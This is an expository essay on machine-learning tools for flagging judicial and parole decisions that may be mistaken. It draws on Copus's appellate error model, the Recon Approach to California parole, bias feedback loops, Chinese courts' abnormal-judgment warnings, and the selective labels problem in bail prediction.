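The data came from the court's docket sheets for civil cases between 1996 and 2012, excluding appeals from government agencies and habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their detention. The features included the subject of the case, the winner in the lower court, the trial judge, the number of parties and the kind of lawyers. The model could use the trial judge's name because it describes the ruling under appeal, and it is the appeal judges who are assigned by chance. Copus trained the model on 16,357 decisions from 1996 to 2010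 and used it to predict 1,890 from 2011 and 2012.

The predicted probabilities of reversal ranged from 7% to 61% and clustered around 30% to 40%. They were accurate on average, since a rise of one percentage point in the prediction went with a rise of 1.06 points in the actual reversal rate. The model was less good at telling individual cases apart. Given a randomly chosen reversed case and a randomly chosen affirmed one, it would assign the higher probability to the reversed case about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Copus points out that even perfect estimates would fall short of 100% on this measure, because panels are inconsistent. He then modelled the individual judges, predicted how a thousand possible panels would decide each case, and used those predictions to adjust the estimates.

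No one had marked these decisions as right or wrong, so Copus looked for signs that other judges disapproved of them. Decisions with a higher estimated degree of error were more likely to have a dissent, to fare badly later in the same case, and to be criticized in later opinions. Each additional percentage point of estimated error was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the dissent rate. Among decisions with a degree of error above 70%, 29% had a dissent, compared with about 17% of published decisions overall (83 of 498).

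This is good evidence that the model finds rulings that other judges dislike, which is what Copus set out to show. It is weaker evidence that those rulings were mistakes, and no new panel reheard the cases. The checks also covered only published opinions, since judges rarely dissent from unpublished ones or cite them. Almost 90% of federal appeals decisions are unpublished, and Copus thinks these especially need more attention.

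The range of the predictions also keeps some errors from scoring high. When the court affirms, the degree of error equals the predicted probability of reversal, so in the first model no affirmance could score above 61%, while a reversal could score as high as 93%. A list of everything above 70% would contain only reversals and omit everyone whose appeal the court had wrongly rejected. Part of the link with dissents might also arise because judges dissent more often from reversals in general. Scores for parole denials are limited in the same way. In the crude model based on psychologists' ratings, no denial could score more than 0.53, while a grant to a high-risk candidate would score 0.99. A reviewer who wants to find wrongful denials has to rank them separately from grants.

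Past decisions can also make errors harder to detect in cases that judges neglected. Copus defines the degree of error by what panels would decide after careful evaluation, but the data record what they did decide, sometimes in a hurry. If 75% of panels would reverse a case after reading it carefully, but those panels wrongly affirm one time in five, the expected estimate of the reversal rate falls to 60% (0.75 × 0.8), and an affirmance looks less suspicious than it should. Copus worries most about people who appeal without a lawyer, because court staff often draft the decisions in their cases and judges may only skim the drafts. One remedy is to rank these appeals against each other instead of against all appeals. In *Attention Supplicants*, a review of Copus's article, Michalski (2020) asks whether a just decision requires full attention. If it does, a better ranking will help only the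 cases that move up the list.

Copus's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, also applies the approach to California parole hearings, using an original dataset. The parole analysis is meant to show the potential of "synthetically crowdsourced" decisions, in which a model stands in for the combined judgement of many commissioners. A parole screen would need a different check from the one Copus used on appeals, because later panels don't cite or criticise parole decisions the way later courts do with appeal rulings.

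### The Recon Approach

Bell and colleagues propose a "Recon Approach" to parole with two functions. Reconnaissance means studying patterns across a whole set of decisions, partly to find out whether the system is unfair. Reconsideration means picking out individual decisions for a second look.

An analyst can look for these decisions by comparing each case with its nearest neighbours, the past cases most like it on a chosen set of factors. The analyst measures how far apart the cases are on those factors, then checks the outcomes of the closest ones. In a display that Bell and colleagues built from 426 hearings, the user describes an imaginary candidate, such as someone who has served 14 years for second-degree murder. Similar real hearings appear around the candidate as circles, green for grants and red for denials, and dotted rings mark stricter definitions of similarity. A smaller ring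 contains closer matches but fewer of them, which is the same trade-off that Copus's imaginary judge faces.

In one example, the board grants parole 90% of the time to candidates who have served a long time, taken part in many programmes and kept a clean recent record. The tool flags the 10% who are denied. If there were 1,000 such hearings, 100 people would get a second look. The tool detects only exceptions to a pattern, so it would list the same 100 whether the board had been wrong about all of them or none.

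Two good models may also flag different people. Bell and colleagues fitted two decision trees to the same parole hearings from 2014 and 2015. One tree first divided candidates by whether a psychologist had rated them low risk, and the other by whether they had broken a prison rule in the past five years. The trees predicted decisions about equally well. One branch of the first tree held candidates rated medium or high risk who had gone more than six years without a disciplinary write-up. The board had refused 60 of them and granted parole to 27, so a refusal in that branch has a degree of error of 0.31 (27 out of 87). The second tree groups the same people differently and may give them different scores. Laqueur and Copus would choose the model that predicts best, but that rule doesn't help when two models predict equally well. A cautious reviewer could start with the denials that both models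 flag.

Bell and colleagues would periodically compare the flagged cases with a random sample. If reviewers overturn more of the random cases than the flagged ones, the tool needs adjusting. This is a low bar, since a tool that only matches random selection is useless. The random sample can also be used to estimate how much the tool misses. If reviewers reread 100 flagged denials and 100 random ones, without knowing which were which, and overturned 20 of the flagged denials and 5 of the random ones, flagging would have found mistakes at four times the rate of random selection. But if 5% of all denials are mistakes, the California board made about 131 mistaken denials in 2025, and the flagged list caught only 20 of them. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate that rate precisely (it could easily be 2% or 10%), but without any random sample the board would have no idea how many mistakes remained.

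In 2021 the flagging tool was still unfinished, partly because language software worked best on passages of 500 to 1,000 words, while a parole transcript ran to about 10,000. Current language models can handle documents of that length. Hong (2023), in *Project Recon*, analysed 35,105 California hearings and found that the assigned commissioner significantly influenced the outcome. A screen should leave out chance factors like this. A later project whose researchers include Bell, described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Equity in Parole-Release Decisions*, also starts from the finding that similar candidates can get different results.

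### Is a mistake whatever most judges would reject?

Laqueur and Copus count a ruling as an error if most judges would think it was one, though they don't claim that the majority is always right. They argue that a screen has to rely on somebody's view because lawyers rarely have an objective test of error. The two would rather help courts apply the courts' own idea of justice than impose theirs. Appeals already work this way, with a larger group of judges correcting a smaller one. Copus adds that federal judges have some democratic legitimacy, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, and that consistent rulings help people plan even when the shared view is flawed.

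One objection is that the unusual ruling may be the one that got the case right. Copus answers that people readily imagine themselves as the brave and wise judge whom the majority would overrule, but that for most judges, most of the time, the more realistic danger is an injustice that nobody notices. This is a reasonable argument for reviewing unusual rulings first. If mistakes are more common among them than among ordinary rulings, reviewers will find more mistakes by starting there, even if most of the unusual rulings are right.

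Some rulings look unusual only because the model lacks a fact, such as a threat the candidate made during the hearing. If most commissioners would also have refused him, the model's high estimate of the degree of error is wrong by Laqueur and Copus's definition, and a reviewer who reads the transcript can see why. On this point, Bell and colleagues cite Judge Louis Goodman, who argued in 1958 that apparent disparities between sentences come from judging each case on its own facts.

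A second look helps less when a judge is right about something that most of her colleagues get wrong. She may read a statute correctly while the others follow an old habit. Most of them would reject her ruling, so it counts as an error by definition, and a reviewer with the same habit will agree. Laqueur and Copus accept that minority views are important to the progress of justice, but reply that judges remain free to change their minds and that a model trained on recent rulings will change with them. But judges may change their minds because a colleague ruled differently first, and a screen that sends every such ruling back to the majority makes such changes harder. Judges who expect the extra scrutiny may also avoid unusual rulings, much as visa officers had a reason not to grant red-rated applications.

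"Degree of disagreement" would be a more accurate name for what the model estimates. Likely disagreement is a good reason to open a file, but the reviewer should then ask whether the decision was wrong on the facts and the law, not whether colleagues would have decided the same way. A board worried about wrongful refusals could also send only the unusual denials for review. Commissioners would then not have their grants reviewed, including those where they alone saw that a man was safe to release.

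## What if the usual decision is the unjust one?

A model trained on biased decisions rates the usual denials as normal, even when they are wrongful. A board that reviews only its unusual denials can therefore miss most of the wrongful ones. Comparing decisions with one another reduces noise, but it may reduce bias or make it worse, depending largely on whether the model can distinguish the people the bias affects.

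### Two groups with equal merits

Suppose a board hears 1,000 candidates from each of two groups. The groups are equally fit for release, but the board grants parole to 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. If a model's features reveal each candidate's group and nothing else that matters, it outputs 0.80 for group 1 and 0.30 for group 2. A model that can't tell the groups apart outputs the overall rate, 0.55, for everyone. The two models therefore give the same decisions different degrees of error:

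| Decision | Number | Degree of error if the model can tell the groups apart | Degree of error if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, granted | 800 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Group 1, denied | 200 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Group 2, granted | 300 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Group 2, denied | 700 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If the board uses the model that can tell the groups apart and reverses every decision with a degree of error above 0.5, it releases the 200 people it had refused in group 1 and takes parole away from the 300 it had approved in group 2. Everyone in group 1 is then paroled and everyone in group 2 stays in prison. The gap in parole rates widens from 50 percentage points to 100, the largest bias possible, even though the reversals remove all the noise by making the board treat all members of a group alike.

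The model that can't distinguish the groups flags all 900 denials. Reversing them releases everyone and closes the gap, but the model flags the denials because they are less common than grants, not because they are unjust. If the board had granted parole to only 10% of group 2, the overall grant rate would have been 45%. The same rule would then have flagged all 900 grants, and reversing those would have kept everyone in prison.

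Having a person review each flagged decision, as a sensible board would, can widen the gap even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Suppose that 90% of each group should be released and that every grant was correct. The board has then wrongly refused 100 people in group 1 and 600 in group 2. The reviewer reads only the flagged denials. If the model can tell the groups apart, she reads 200 files, all from group 1, and corrects 100 of them. Group 1's grant rate rises to 90% while group 2's stays at 30%, so the gap grows to 60 points. If the model can't tell the groups apart, she reads all 900 denials, and both groups end up at 90%.

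### Proxies for group membership

A model that leaves out race can still tell groups apart if other features are proxies for race, meaning they correlate with it. Suppose one yes/no feature, such as growing up in a certain region, has no bearing on fitness for release and doesn't itself influence commissioners, but is more common in group 1. Suppose also, for the next table, that the share of group 1 with the feature equals the share of group 2 without it.

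| Share of group 1 with the feature | Prediction for people with it | Prediction for people without it | Gap after reversing every decision above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 points |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 40 points |
| 75% | 0.675 | 0.425 | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 80 points |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 100 points |

Reversing the flagged decisions narrows the original 50-point gap if the proxy is weak and widens it if the proxy correctly identifies the group of more than three-quarters of people. Real models fall between the extremes, and dozens of weak proxies can together predict group as well as a strong one. An analyst can check how well the features reveal group by training a second model to guess each person's group from them.

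Real groups also differ in ways that are relevant to the decision, so part of a gap between their outcomes may be justified. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied bail in New York City, where judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants. They attributed two-thirds of that gap to the decisions themselves rather than to differences in defendants' risk of misconduct before trial. A flagging model trained on those decisions would learn the whole gap as normal.

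### How a flagging tool could reinforce its own blind spots

People often suggested that Bell and colleagues drop their study of the whole parole system and build only the tool that flags cases. Such a tool could learn from its reviewers by treating each reversal as a success and flagging similar cases. Bell and colleagues argue that this would perpetuate inequity. If being Black lowers a candidate's chance of parole, the tool is less likely to classify a Black candidate's denial as unusual, so it flags fewer of these denials and reviewers reverse fewer. The tool then learns to flag such cases even less often.

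The tool's success rate would not reveal this. In the example of the perfect reviewer, half of the flagged denials in group 1 were mistakes, which looks like a good result even though 600 of the 700 unread denials in group 2 were also mistakes.

Bell and colleagues were reasoning about a tool they had not built. The loop they describe depends on reviewers reading only the cases the tool flags. A board could weaken that loop by also reviewing denials at random and training the tool on the results. Of 100 denials chosen at random from the example, about 78 would come from group 2, and the reviewer would overturn about 67 of them. Random review works only if reviewers don't share the commissioners' bias.

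Even without a bias against a group, a tool that learns from reversals would concentrate on factors that affect many cases. It might neglect a factor that matters greatly to a few people, such as needing a sign-language interpreter, and it could not detect the effect of a factor that nobody had recorded. Bell and colleagues therefore want commissioners, candidates and their lawyers, researchers, legislators and members of the public to help choose the factors, and to be asked again as views change. The developers would publish the factors they chose and rejected, with their reasons, so that outsiders could see what the tool might miss.

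Their main remedy, though, is to study the whole system before flagging anything. If the study showed that being Black lowered a candidate's chance of parole, the tool could flag a Black candidate's denial whenever the model would have predicted a grant for an otherwise identical candidate who was not Black. In the two-group example, this would flag all 700 denials in group 2, because the prediction for each would rise from 0.30 to 0.80. The method requires race as an input, which raises legal questions. It also changes only race, so if a biased psychologist had given the candidate an unfairly high risk rating, the hypothetical candidate would have that rating too.

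Bell and colleagues also suggest looking for unusual cases within each racial group and matching each group's share of reviews to its share of the prison population. That share may still be too small for a group the board often refuses. If reviewers in the example split 200 reviews equally between the two groups, they would read half of group 1's denials but only one in seven of group 2's. Dividing the reviews in proportion to denials would give everyone who was refused the same chance of review.

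### Studying the whole parole system

In a system-wide analysis, researchers look at which facts go with a grant or a denial across thousands of hearings, and then consider whether those facts should matter. The team behind the Recon Approach first had to get the data. California's corrections department released the hearing transcripts but withheld candidates' race. After about nine months of negotiation and a lawsuit, a court ruled that the data were public. An official also asked the team to drop a researcher who had earlier found racial disparity in parole, and suggested the board's general counsel as a replacement, but the team refused.

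The next step was to turn the conversation at each hearing into a table of facts. Bell and colleagues preferred to extract the facts from the transcripts rather than have commissioners fill in a form after each hearing, because the commissioners' answers might be influenced by their decisions. In one case they found, a commissioner denied parole and said that the candidate disputed part of the offence. At a later hearing, another commissioner granted parole and said that the candidate didn't dispute it, although the candidate's account hadn't changed.

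For her thesis, Hong used transcripts from 2007 to 2019. Research assistants labelled 55 factors by hand in 688 hearings, and software extracted 18 factors from nearly all of the 35,105 hearings. Hong fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of parole while holding the others constant. Odds are the chance of a grant divided by the chance of a denial, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. When given one hearing that ended in a grant and one that ended in a denial, the regression assigned the grant a higher probability of parole 82% of the time. A version using only basic data, mostly from the department's records, did so 73% of the time.

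The chance of parole depended heavily on the assigned commissioner. Commissioners at the 10th percentile had granted parole in 4.76% of their past hearings, compared with 34.37% for those at the 90th. Part of that gap arose because commissioners worked in different years and at different prisons. After adjusting for the other factors, Hong estimated that moving from the stricter commissioner to the more lenient one multiplied the odds of parole by 2.8, which would raise a 20% chance to about 41%.

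Hong tested whether the choice of commissioner made a difference by shuffling hearings among commissioners who had worked at the same prison in the same year. Repeating the shuffle 10,000 times showed how much their grant rates would vary by chance. The actual rates of 14 of the 52 commissioners fell outside that range. The test is valid only if, within a prison and year, commissioners didn't get systematically easier or harder cases.

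Hong also found racial differences in how often candidates hired a lawyer instead of using one appointed by the board. Hired lawyers appeared at 27.2% of white candidates' hearings, 18.3% of Latino candidates' and 17.7% of Black candidates'. These differences remained after Hong adjusted for facts that candidates would know when deciding whether to hire a lawyer. Hired lawyers spoke almost twice as many words as appointed ones, and having one multiplied the odds of parole by 2.11, which would raise a 20% chance to about 35%. Each further year without a disciplinary infraction raised the odds by about 2%, so it would take at least 30 such years to match the difference associated with a hired lawyer.

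This doesn't prove that hiring a lawyer causes release. Candidates with a job offer were more likely to have hired one, and they may have been stronger candidates in ways the data didn't record. But if even part of the difference is due to the lawyer, people are staying in prison because they can't afford one. A flagging model that includes the type of lawyer would make it look more normal to refuse people with appointed lawyers.

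The effect of race on the parole decision itself is harder to determine. With other factors held constant, Black candidates' odds of parole did not differ significantly from white candidates', and Latino candidates' odds were about 9% lower. But those factors included the psychologist's risk rating. Candidates rated high-risk had about one-nineteenth the odds of parole of those rated low-risk, and ethnicity helped predict the rating even after Hong accounted for other facts the psychologist would have known. If the ratings are biased, comparing only people with the same rating hides part of the bias. Hong is clear that the regression can't establish whether race causes denials and can only help identify where to investigate.

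Extracting the facts was difficult with the technology of the time. In 2021, Bell and colleagues listed two obstacles besides the length of the transcripts, which Hong puts at 20,000 words on average. Language software mixed up different mentions of one subject, such as drug use during the crime and drug use in the family, and it did poorly on questions that took several steps, such as finding every disciplinary report and picking the latest. Hong worked around the length by having experts write keyword rules that selected the relevant passages of each transcript for a language model to read.

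Current language models can handle the length of the hearings and are much better at keeping track of context and combining facts. An analyst would still need hearings labelled by hand to measure how often the models make mistakes. Some questions have no clear answer, however good the software is. Hong's labellers had to decide whether a vocational course taken at a college counted as college education. Better software also doesn't help if an agency withholds its records.

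### What mugshots reveal about judges

Asking people which factors to include works only for factors they can think of. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a model of decisions to find factors that nobody had proposed. They studied US judges deciding whether to jail defendants before trial, a decision that by law should depend on the defendant's risk. They trained the model to predict whether a judge would jail someone, then investigated what it had learned.

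A model given only the defendant's mugshot explained between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions from this model, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features known from psychology, such as apparent trustworthiness, did not account for most of what the model found.

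Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to find out what in a mugshot affected the model's prediction, so they used software to alter one until the predicted chance of detention was as high or as low as possible. This produced pairs of artificial faces that differed in little else. People recruited online guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance, then learned whether they were right. With practice they reached nearly 70% accuracy, and they described the difference in words. The researchers used outsiders to avoid reading their own ideas into the pictures. Once the participants had named one feature, the researchers held it constant, made new pairs and found another.

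Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or "heavy-faced", Ludwig and Mullainathan's term for having a wider, fuller face. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points for heavy faces. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. In a separate experiment, volunteers playing the judge saw faces altered at random and were also more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. That makes a causal effect more plausible, though Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have proved one for real judges. They tentatively conclude that the effect of faces reflects judges' errors rather than real differences in risk.

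A flagging tool that used mugshots would treat jailing an unkempt defendant as normal, and so would hide the pattern Ludwig and Mullainathan discovered. Their method doesn't need outliers, because it looks for what influences the usual decision. A court that learned of the pattern could warn its judges or stop showing them photographs.

### Chinese courts that warn judges about unusual rulings

Chinese courts have put a version of outlier flagging into regular use, though for a different purpose from the Recon Approach. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019) explains why. Judges used to need their superiors' approval before issuing a judgment, which allowed improper interference. The Supreme People's Court abolished the requirement in reforms between 2014 and 2017, but feared that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently, as had already happened in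 some local courts. It therefore required judges to search for similar past cases. Some courts also developed an "abnormal judgment warning", which automatically alerts a judge's superiors when a judgment differs greatly from those in similar cases. In 2019 it was used mainly to monitor criminal sentences.

There is a reasonable case for these systems. *中国法院信息化发展报告 (2017)*, a report on information technology in China's courts, points out that like cases are hard to treat alike across such a large country because each judge can know only a limited number of them. *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?* (Chen and Li, 2020) adds that lawsuits have multiplied while stricter professional standards have reduced the number of judges. Warnings also don't affect most rulings, whereas the old system required approval for all of them. In the city of Yibin, according to the Jamestown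 Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, each court chooses which kinds of case to flag to a higher court, where a person decides whether to intervene.

Much depends on what counts as a similar case. In The Diplomat's article, judges said that the matches were often too loose to be useful, though inexperienced judges could learn from them. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* reports that two official documents, from 2017 and 2018, did not clearly define "similar", in effect leaving judges to decide until a later guideline defined it. Still, Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, examined more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that compulsory searches had greatly broadened the influence of past cases.

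*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork and documents to argue that the technology has become a means of control. Some systems now issue a warning while the judgment is still a draft, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases are similar. According to Luo, judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it, and unusual cases suffer. One provincial high court described the change as "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo gives no figures for how often a warning changes a ruling, so the size of the effect is unclear.

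Warnings given before a ruling also change the data that later warnings rely on. Suppose 70% of judges would decide a certain kind of case one way and 30% the other. If half of the minority give in when warned, the records will show an 85% majority, and the next judge who disagrees will look more unusual than the last. The majority view will appear better supported even though no new argument has persuaded anyone. A review after the ruling, by someone with no power over the judge's career, puts less pressure on judges to conform and leaves a record of the original disagreement.

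### Does correcting single cases prop up an unjust system?

Some critics would object to a flagging tool even if it worked well. If an institution is unjust as a whole, correcting some of its decisions may make it look fair and weaken the demand for change. Bell and colleagues acknowledge the danger of using sophisticated technology to hide existing problems. They consider this danger acute in American criminal law because of mass incarceration. They also admit that a board could use their tools to reverse only a handful of decisions and then boast that it treats like cases alike.

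Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Studying Up*, criticise the narrow methods researchers use to judge whether algorithms are fair. Using the debate over pretrial risk assessment as their example, they want researchers to look "upward", at those who hold power. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) shows why the choice of subject matters, describing bail hearings of two to five minutes in which judges reproduce racial and economic inequality. Most courts have responded with tools that assess the defendant, which do not by themselves lengthen the hearings.

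Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a similar point about hiring software. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether it can identify good workers. If the software distracts from a broken hiring process, making the software fairer is "a bandage for a bandage". However, Narayanan notes that it is hard to test the further claim that small improvements prevent deeper reform.

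Studying decisions has sometimes helped people who wanted deeper reform. Bell and colleagues point to David Baldus and others, who collected data by hand from thousands of death penalty cases and found that death sentences were more likely when the victim was white than when the victim was Black. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that this evidence did not prove a constitutional violation. But the research led to decades of further litigation, and North Carolina later passed a Racial Justice Act in response to the ruling and to studies of its own death sentences. California's resistance to releasing race data suggests that officials saw the analysis as a threat rather than good publicity.

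The objection is therefore much stronger against a tool that only flags cases than against one that comes with a published study of the whole system. It is also a poor reason to keep someone in prison after a reviewer has found that the denial was wrong, since that person would be waiting for a reform that may never come. But a board shouldn't be able to publish only its corrections. In the two-group example, it could truthfully announce that it had corrected 100 wrongful denials, and readers would learn that the gap had grown from 50 points to 60 only if it also published the grant rates for each group.

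## How can later outcomes show that a decision was a mistake?

A parole board needs evidence from outside its own decisions, such as what people do once they are free, to find refusals that are routine but wrong. If candidates of a certain type almost never reoffend after release, refusing them was probably wrong, even if the board did so routinely. A single outcome is much weaker evidence, because a decision's outcome doesn't always match its quality.

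### Bad results and mistakes

Suppose a patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a heart attack, given everything the doctor could know. The doctor sends the patient home, and the patient has a heart attack that night. The doctor was unlucky but not mistaken, since testing every such patient would mean 999 pointless tests for each useful one. Now suppose a judge releases a man who has a 60% chance of missing his court date, and he turns up. If 60% is more risk than the court should accept, the judge made a mistake that happened to do no harm.

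How much risk is acceptable depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as running an unnecessary test. If the chance of a heart attack is *p*, the expected harm of not testing is 50*p* and the expected harm of testing is 1 − *p*. Testing is better whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. Sending home an untested patient with a 5% risk is then a mistake, even though 19 out of 20 such patients will be fine.

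A *New York Times* quiz gave researchers an unusually large set of decisions to sort in this way. In March 2021 the newspaper showed readers street photographs and asked whether each neighbourhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 million answers about 10,000 photographs. It gives the example of a photograph that happens to show the only Trump supporter's house, with a prominent flag, in a neighbourhood that mostly backed Biden. Anyone who answers "Trump" is wrong but has made the best guess the picture allows.

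They therefore trained a model to estimate how neighbourhoods that look like each photograph usually voted, and counted an answer as a mistake only if it went against that estimate. Individual readers were right about 63% of the time. Most of their errors came from uninformative photographs and from disagreement between readers. Shared misreadings, such as overestimating how strongly pickup trucks indicated Trump support, contributed less.

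### Chess, where a computer knows the right move

The quiz model could only estimate the best guess, but in some chess positions a computer can establish the right move for certain. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) used positions with six or fewer pieces. Programmers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games. The resulting table shows whether each position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly.

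In this study, a blunder is a move that worsens the result the player could have forced, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. The game's final result doesn't affect this, so a player who throws away a certain win has blundered even if the opponent then blunders too and the player still wins.

Anderson and his co-authors didn't use ordinary chess programs as the standard, although these easily beat the best humans, because such a program may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. Picking the lower-rated move is then not a mistake. Auditors of courts and hospitals can't avoid this problem because they have no table of solved cases.

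Anderson and colleagues used 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from grandmaster tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, because no move can make those worse. They compared three possible predictors of a blunder: the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their simplest measures of difficulty were the number of legal moves and the number of those that were blunders. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than skill or time did, even though skill has a large effect on results. Under the usual rating system, where a win is worth 1 point, a player can expect to score about 0.91 points a game against someone rated 400 points lower.

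If other decisions work as chess does, a hospital that wants fewer mistakes should look for the kinds of case that doctors in general tend to get wrong before it looks for weak doctors. But the evidence from chess is only suggestive, because the number of bad options varies from one position to another. When nine of ten legal moves are blunders, a player choosing at random will blunder nine times in ten. A parole panel always has the same two options, so difficult parole cases must be difficult for other reasons.

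### Predicting the outcome, then checking it

Outside chess, researchers usually train a model to predict an outcome from facts that were available when the decision was made. They then pick out decisions that conflict with the predictions and check what happened to the people those decisions were about.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to bail. The data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 for whom a judge had to decide on pretrial release. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to a 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, the judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The model predicted missed dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

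The riskiest 1% of defendants had an average predicted risk of 62.6%, yet judges released nearly half of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. If the judges had spotted the reliable ones, by their manner in court or by something else that no one recorded, few of those released should have missed court.

The same check is impossible for jailed defendants, who had no chance to miss court. This selective labels problem can also distort the model's predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, which they can see but the records omit, and release the other young defendants. A model trained on released defendants then learns only how young people without tattoos behave. It will predict the same behaviour for those with tattoos, which may make jailing them look like a mistake.

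Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. Suppose judges release 80 of 100 defendants with identical records, and 8 of the 80 miss court. If the judges had released everyone, between 8 and 28 would have missed court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that together would narrow the range to a single number. The first is that, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved. The second is that everyone had a real chance of release. Both are doubtful in a courtroom, because judges see more than the records contain and jail some people almost automatically.

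Researchers have several ways to narrow the range, some of them little more than rules of thumb. The main methods are to compare lenient decision makers with strict ones, to use chance differences in who made the decision, and to follow people who were refused at first but released later. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives the common methods a firmer statistical basis and tests them in criminal justice.

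### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

The releases of high-risk defendants in New York have two obvious explanations. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have judged it correctly and thought jail too harsh. One way to find out is to ask judges for their predictions. In 1977–78, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded their predictions of whether 960 defendants would reoffend. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and actual reoffending was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

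New York's judges left no such predictions, so Kleinberg and his co-authors used the stricter judges' decisions about whom to jail to infer how judges ranked defendants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) proposed this technique, known as contraction. It works because cases went largely to whichever judge was on duty, so lenient and strict judges at the same courthouse heard similar cases.

The most lenient fifth of judges released 829 of every 1,000 defendants, and the next fifth released 66 fewer. The most lenient judges released people like the 66 whom the next fifth jailed, so the later behaviour of such people is on record. An analyst can remove the 66 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judges' 829 releases and count the missed court dates among the rest, without having to guess what a jailed person would have done.

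In the table, the number of the 829 who missed court (120) is invented, but the percentage reductions and the numbers jailed come from Kleinberg and colleagues.

| Whom the court jails, beyond those the lenient judges jailed | Extra people in jail | People who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 120 |
| The people the stricter judges chose | 66 | 108 |
| The 66 with the highest predicted risk | 66 | 96 |
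| Just enough high-risk people to match the stricter judges' result | 28 | 108 |

The stricter judges could have drawn all 66 from the riskiest 12% of defendants by jailing people in order of predicted risk, but only about 22 came from that group. The other 44 were lower-risk people who went to jail while riskier ones went home. A judge who dislikes jailing people might knowingly release a risky defendant, but this doesn't explain jailing a safer one instead, unless the judge had some other aim.

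The comparison would be unfair to the stricter judges if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that the records don't show. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on people the lenient judges released, then used it to predict the behavior of people the stricter judges released. The predictions were accurate on average, which they would not have been if the lenient judges had released unusually safe people.

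Contraction also can't assess decisions about people whom even the most lenient judges would jail. They made up 17% of defendants in New York bail cases, but Laqueur and Copus point out that even the most lenient commissioner on a parole board could refuse most candidates. If that commissioner grants parole to 40%, the method can't assess the decisions about the other 60%. It can show which additional defendants to jail, but not which jailed defendants the court could safely have released.

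Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a rule under which the court releases defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the safest. They filled in the missing outcomes for defendants whom the rule would release but judges had jailed, using similar defendants whom judges had released. They report that the rule could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The filled-in outcomes are the weak point of these estimates. Under the harshest assumption they tried, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court, the gains in the working paper shrink to about 14% and 19%.

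The simulation assumed that judges would always follow the rule, but the researchers suggested leaving the decisions to judges. Software would either warn a judge who was about to release a very high-risk defendant or give a recommendation in every case, which the judge could overrule. Only a field trial could show how judges would respond.

The same study also provides a rare test of judgmental bootstrapping in court, because it trained a model of D as well as the model of Y. Jailing the extra 66 people in the order predicted by the model of D would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the judges' own choices and 20.1% for the model of Y. Averaging out the judges' inconsistency therefore achieved about a third of the model of Y's improvement over the judges. The rest required learning from outcomes, presumably because the judges shared some errors that a model of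 D would copy.

Outcomes can also reveal a bias against a group that a model of D may fail to detect. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang that compared Black and white defendants with similar chances of release. If judges had held both groups to the same standard, the groups should have been rearrested at similar rates. The Black defendants were rearrested at a lower rate, which suggests that they had to be safer than white defendants to be released.

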